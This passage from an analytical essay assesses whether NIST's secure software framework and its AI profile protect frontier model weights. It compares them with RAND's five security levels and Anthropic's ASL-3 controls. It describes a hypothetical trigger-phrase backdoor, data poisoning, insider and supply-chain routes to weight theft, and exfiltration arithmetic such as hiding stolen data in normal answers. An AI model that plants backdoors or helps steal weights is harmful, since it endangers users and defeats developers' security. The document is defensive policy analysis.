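Six months later, a customer discovers that a certain phrase makes the model recommend a dangerous drug dose. A payroll company could patch its program within days, but a lab may have to retrain, and under RV.2.2 it should consider the time and expense of rebuilding. It should also already have criteria for withdrawing a model and returning to an earlier version. To find the cause (RV.3.1), investigators would want to search the training data for the phrase, which they can do only if the lab kept the data. Keeping it is only a consideration under PS.1.2, so a lab could follow every recommendation and still be unable to find out how the backdoor got in.

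An assessor who reviewed checkpoint 40 would also struggle to judge how well the lab had done each step. Booth and colleagues name only a few of these records themselves, including attestations about the integrity and provenance of training datasets. They describe what to do and leave how to do it to implementation examples that NIST was considering for a later edition. Without them, readers have the examples in SP 800-218, which NIST wrote for ordinary software. Those examples don't cover the six new tasks, which are not in SP 800-218. A lab cannot learn from either document how much analysis for poisoned data is enough.

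SP 800-218A covers only cybersecurity risk and refers readers to other NIST publications for privacy, bias and intellectual property. A perfect record therefore wouldn't show that the model is safe in a wider sense. For example, checkpoint 40 could pass every step and still reproduce copyrighted articles.

### Comments on the draft

Some of these limits drew objections before NIST finished the text. In *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*, M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, suggested organizing the document around an AI development life cycle, since building a model involves steps that building software does not. It also asked for more about supply chains, because most organizations will use models built by others, and for guidance on AI coding tools.

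NIST kept the software life cycle for consistency with SSDF 1.1 and encouraged readers to adapt it. The final text does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, on the assumption that developers should check all of it. This principle is sound, but it does not help a team whose tools produce code faster than anyone can review it.

OpenPolicy (2024), a company that works with AI security vendors, asked for automated checks, continuous monitoring and attention to risks that extend beyond a model's development. Its partners sell tools of this kind, so it had a commercial interest in these requests, though the gap it pointed to is real. The draft already included PO.5.3, which covers monitoring in development environments, but NIST seems to have moved slightly away from addressing risks after development. The draft wording that OpenPolicy quotes recommends, under PO.5.1, limiting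 resource usage by "AI model users", and the final version adds "during model development".

### Mapping the profile to security controls

NIST has since started a project that could make the profile easier to assess. In the summer of 2025, it announced Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), a series of overlays based on the SP 800-53 catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). A control overlay is a selection of controls from this catalog, tailored to a particular technology or situation.

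Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, say the overlays are needed because existing guidelines are "often very high-level" and organizations need ones they can assess consistently. Vassilev also co-authored the profile, and the criticism applies fairly well to it. SP 800-53 has a companion volume of assessment procedures, so assessors do not have to invent their own tests for its controls.

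Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrate the method with model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to plant a backdoor or degrade its performance. They list controls that could help, including least privilege (AC-06), protection of stored information (SC-28) and integrity checks (SI-07). An organization would tailor these to its AI systems, compare them with the controls it already has, and fill the gaps. The same method could make the profile more specific about multi-party authorization, which is one of five examples in PS.1.3. SP 800-53 has an optional control called dual authorization, with a blank in which the organization names the actions that require two people. An overlay for AI developers could select that control and fill in the blank with "reading or copying model weights", which would give assessors a definite measure to test.

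One of the five planned use cases is for AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping of SP 800-53 controls to the model artifacts and practices in SP 800-218A and in a draft NIST guide on the misuse of foundation models. A NIST outline (2026) indicates that the series will address deployment and maintenance as well as training, so the overlays could also cover the serving machines that the profile leaves out.

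In the same outline, NIST plans to write the overlays for systems of "moderate" impact, a federal category for systems whose compromise would do serious but not severe or catastrophic harm. This assumption would suit a frontier lab badly, because anyone who accepts Anthropic's view that frontier models could upend national security would put those models' weights in the high category. NIST has said that it will revisit the assumption in light of feedback, and that organizations will be free to ignore the overlays.

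Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal 2026 (which began in October 2025). In January 2026 it released only an outline, for predictive AI such as résumé screening, and moved the target for the first drafts to April–June. The outline was still the latest document on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page when NIST updated it on October 20.

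That day's news was that COSAiS had become COSIS, because an executive order of September 29 had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents that NIST had already issued, including SP 800-218A, keep their wording. SP 800-53 already uses the prefix SI for its controls on system and information integrity, so the abbreviation may soon have two meanings in assessments. The volume for developers is fourth in a planned series of five. NIST describes the mapping as "resources pending", and it hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

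## How far the practices protect model weights

Until those overlays exist, a lab has to judge for itself how well the SSDF would protect its weights, which depends on the lab's aim. Most SSDF tasks reduce the number of vulnerabilities in software. A few, such as signing releases under PS.2.1, let people check that nobody has altered a file. Fewer still, mainly PS.1.1 and the profile's PS.1.3, help keep the weights secret.

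A lab can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. Even if a lab's code is excellent, an employee can still steal its weights by copying them to a hard drive. A company that publishes its weights no longer needs to keep them secret, but its customers still need to know that nobody has tampered with their copy.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), deals only with keeping weights secret. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They also defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

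| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | The SSDF, weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to weights, multi-party authorization, staff screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, strict allowlisting, SLSA Level 3 |
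| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, armed guards |

The SSDF is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL2. Each level includes everything below it, so a lab would need the SSDF at every higher level too. But SL2 does not cover insiders, and most of the measures RAND adds above SL2 concern who can access the weights, which machines hold them, and how much data can leave those machines, rather than how a lab writes software.

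RAND chose concrete measures partly because an organization can follow a very flexible framework and still be insecure, which is a fair criticism of relying on the SSDF alone. RAND also acknowledged that a fixed list can distract a company from its particular needs, and it did not intend the levels as a compliance standard.

The levels are expert judgments rather than measurements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5.

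### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out. The protections include more than 100 security controls, and several of the main ones have a counterpart in the SSDF or the AI profile.

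| Anthropic's control | Closest task | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control over access to weights | PS.1.3 | Direct, but only as one of five examples |
| Binary allowlisting on staff devices | PO.5.2, securing developers' devices | General; the profile adds no AI-specific advice |
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | PO.5.1, separating and protecting environments | Loose; the profile suggests no cap on total outgoing data |
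| Signed code changes and extra reviews | PS.1.1, PW.7.2 | Close |
| Scanning of outside packages | PW.4.4 | Close |
| Signature checks in the build process, using SLSA | PS.3.2 | Close |

Binary allowlisting lets a device run only programs on an approved list, so if an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it won't start. Allowlisting and the last three controls in the table are useful at any software company. The bandwidth limit, which Anthropic considered its most unusual and experimental control, fits the SSDF's practices least well. A lab could adopt it to carry out PO.5.1, but a lab that had never thought of it would be unlikely to get the idea from that task.

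*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, estimates that frontier labs are at roughly SL3. It notes that Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4, including allowlisting and bandwidth limits, although Anthropic enforces the bandwidth limits in the network and RAND calls for enforcing them in hardware. The essay does not explain the basis for its overall estimate.

### Why a bandwidth limit slows a thief

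The weights of some frontier models had already reached one terabyte when RAND wrote its report. At 1.25 gigabytes a second, an intruder with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a file of that size in about 13 minutes, possibly before the security team had responded to the first alert.

If the server holding the weights could send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for a research server, the same theft would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

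A thief can shorten the theft by stealing less. Models often work reasonably well with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file. The theft would still take more than 28 years.

The limit offers less protection when it is loose enough for researchers to work. RAND also suggests allowing each researcher one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One corrupt researcher would need 1,000 months to remove the terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20, or two for the smaller file. Together the accounts could send out 60 percent of the terabyte in a year, far above the total of 1 percent that RAND mentions in the same passage, so a lab would have to choose between the two figures.

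Servers that answer customers are even harder to restrict. If a cluster sends out 10 million answers a day, averaging two kilobytes each, its normal traffic is 20 gigabytes. An intruder who could disguise stolen data as answers and use that whole volume could take a terabyte of weights in 50 days. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful at little cost, and others ineffective and very disruptive.

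Anthropic called its own limits on outbound data preliminary and did not publish a rate. In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said that setting the limits also forced it to learn how data left its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect. Detection matters because a slow theft will eventually succeed if nobody notices it.

Bandwidth limits also protect only large files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques that improve models, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. Much of this knowledge is in source code and documents, so the SSDF's advice on restricting access to code may protect it better than a bandwidth limit.

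### A compromised dependency

In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Test versions of PyTorch downloaded it automatically. If a lab installed such a package on a training cluster, the attacker's code could run on the same machines as the model weights.

The SSDF is most useful against this kind of attack. A lab following PW.4.4 would check the integrity and provenance of outside components, and could have noticed that the package came from the wrong place. These checks would have done less against the backdoor discovered in March 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. One of the project's maintainers had planted it, so the releases were authentic, and scanners for publicly known flaws would not have detected it before it was disclosed. RAND warns that SLSA does not rule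 out malicious code from the supplier either, and that a product can meet SLSA while depending on components that don't.

Once malicious code is running inside a training job, it can read whatever the job can read. Two-party control won't stop it, because no person is requesting access. Monitoring under PO.5.3 might reveal that the code is copying the weights, and a bandwidth limit would give the monitoring team time to act. To make such an attack less likely, RAND also recommends that labs use as little outside code as possible in any program that touches the weights. This would be a lot of work, because popular machine-learning platforms have so many dependencies that RAND expects them to fail a strict security review.

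### An insider with approved access

A researcher who wants to sell the weights may also have a legitimate reason to request access to them. If a colleague approves the request, the researcher can copy the file before the permission expires. Requiring this approval, known as two-party control, leaves a record and may deter the theft, but prevents it only if the colleague becomes suspicious. Code review and signatures neither deter nor prevent this kind of theft.

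The profile's recommendation to permit only indirect access to weights would help more, but Booth and colleagues do not explain what indirect access involves. RAND describes several options at SL3. Researchers could use an interface that exchanges only text, or one that exchanges only the numbers needed for fine-tuning. They could run any code on a server with a cap on its output, or work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.

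Even a function that returns a single weight can expose the whole model, because a researcher can call it repeatedly. RAND also notes that much of the software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so a lab would have to replace it or move that work into the isolated room.

RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the output-limited servers, 50 use the isolated network, and 20 copy the weights. Some of its experts insisted on reducing access to the low tens of people, and others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

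Screening can also help. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The SSDF's staff tasks (PO.2) cover roles, training and management support for secure development, so a lab would need to look elsewhere for an insider program.

Anthropic did not commit to stopping this researcher under its ASL-3 standard, because the standard excluded insiders who could request access to systems that process weights. RAND counts insiders among the attackers an SL3 system should stop, so Anthropic's commitment fell short of SL3, even though some of its individual controls went further.

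### Cloud hosts and contractors

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that a lab's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. Anthropic had promised that its ASL-3 protections would withstand corporate espionage teams, but it runs Claude in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, two of which build competing frontier models. Habryka wrote that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and read the weights from memory. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

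Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said he could not discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the policy was changed in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, and that this dealt with the objection.

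That defense works only if a cloud company's executives count as Anthropic's insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought that people at a partner company could be insiders, but said he had associated "sophisticated" insiders with authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that most data center managers don't have that access, so Anthropic's promise still covers attacks by them. Habryka's is the more natural reading of the policy, which listed "internal employees" among the attackers it covered.

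The practical danger is harder to judge. Habryka himself estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system is designed so that no employee, however senior, can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in it. This is a good answer to fears about a rogue administrator, but it is less reassuring about a team that can take the hardware apart. In 2024, RAND noted that confidential computing on AI chips, which protects data while a chip is using it, did not yet withstand physical attacks.

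Habryka is right that a lab can protect its weights from its own staff and still depend on the honesty and skill of the company hosting them, even if the theft he describes is unlikely. The SSDF offers little help, because the profile leaves deployment out of scope and suggests only that companies agree on who does what. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval and audit logs. RAND is stricter. At SL3 it would bar machines that store weights from serving other organizations, and it doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4.

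The clearest known leaks of weights also involved outsiders, who did not have to break into the developers' systems. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024 through a customer with early access.

In a more recent incident, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off anyone who depends on its servers. The essay also says that a misconfigured website system at Anthropic revealed information about Mythos early that spring, and that the company accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. PS.1.1 is relevant to the exposed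 code. The contractor's access was an account management problem, which secure coding would not have fixed.

### Code written mostly by AI

The profile's assumption that developers evaluate all code before using it becomes hard to meet when AI writes most of a lab's code.

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day, and a colleague could carefully review 300 lines an hour. Reviewing a day's code took 20 minutes. If AI tools multiply the engineer's output by 30, the review takes 10 hours, so the colleague has to skim, skip some of the code or use automated tools to help.

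In May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. A lab that does this can still claim to carry out PW.7, which allows automated analysis. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same flaw twice. An attacker who manipulates the model could also affect both steps.

The profile makes two suggestions that would help, though it lists both only as considerations. Under PO.4.1, a lab would require human approval for security checks above a certain level of risk. Under PW.1.1, it would check that a model does not make significant security decisions without a human involved. RAND is firmer and requires at SL3 that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code. At SL4 it adds a delay, such as 24 hours, so that others have time to spot and block a malicious change. This is practical only if the sensitive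 code is small and rarely changes. It is therefore especially important to keep the programs that guard the weights short and simple when AI writes most of the code.

### Evidence that labs follow the framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends that frontier AI firms "consider adhering" to the SSDF, the AI profile and SLSA. The Forum, an industry body, drew on its member companies' publications and discussions with their security experts. The brief is therefore reasonable evidence that people at these companies consider the SSDF relevant, but it does not show that any of the companies follows it.

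Anthropic made a stronger statement in its ASL-3 report, where it said its security program incorporates standards from the SSDF and SP 800-53. It did not specify which SSDF tasks it carries out or how thoroughly. Since producers may choose the practices that suit them, "incorporates" could mean anything from a few tasks to all 42.

The report lists Anthropic's security certifications, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and mentions that third-party audits of the initial design of the ASL-3 controls led to suggestions for improvement. Some of the evidence for these certifications and audits, such as access logs, would also be relevant to the SSDF. But certification under other standards does not establish that a lab follows the SSDF. Because the ASL-3 audits covered the initial design, they also do not establish that the controls work.

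Google, Microsoft and Amazon may have signed the federal attestation for software they sell to the government, but the attestation would not establish how they protect a cluster used to train models.

Simulated attacks, which Anthropic already pays outside specialists to carry out, would provide better evidence, but its report does not give the results. If a lab published how often such attacks reached the weights, how long they took and which controls stopped them, outsiders could begin to judge how much protection comes from the SSDF tasks and how much from measures such as bandwidth limits.
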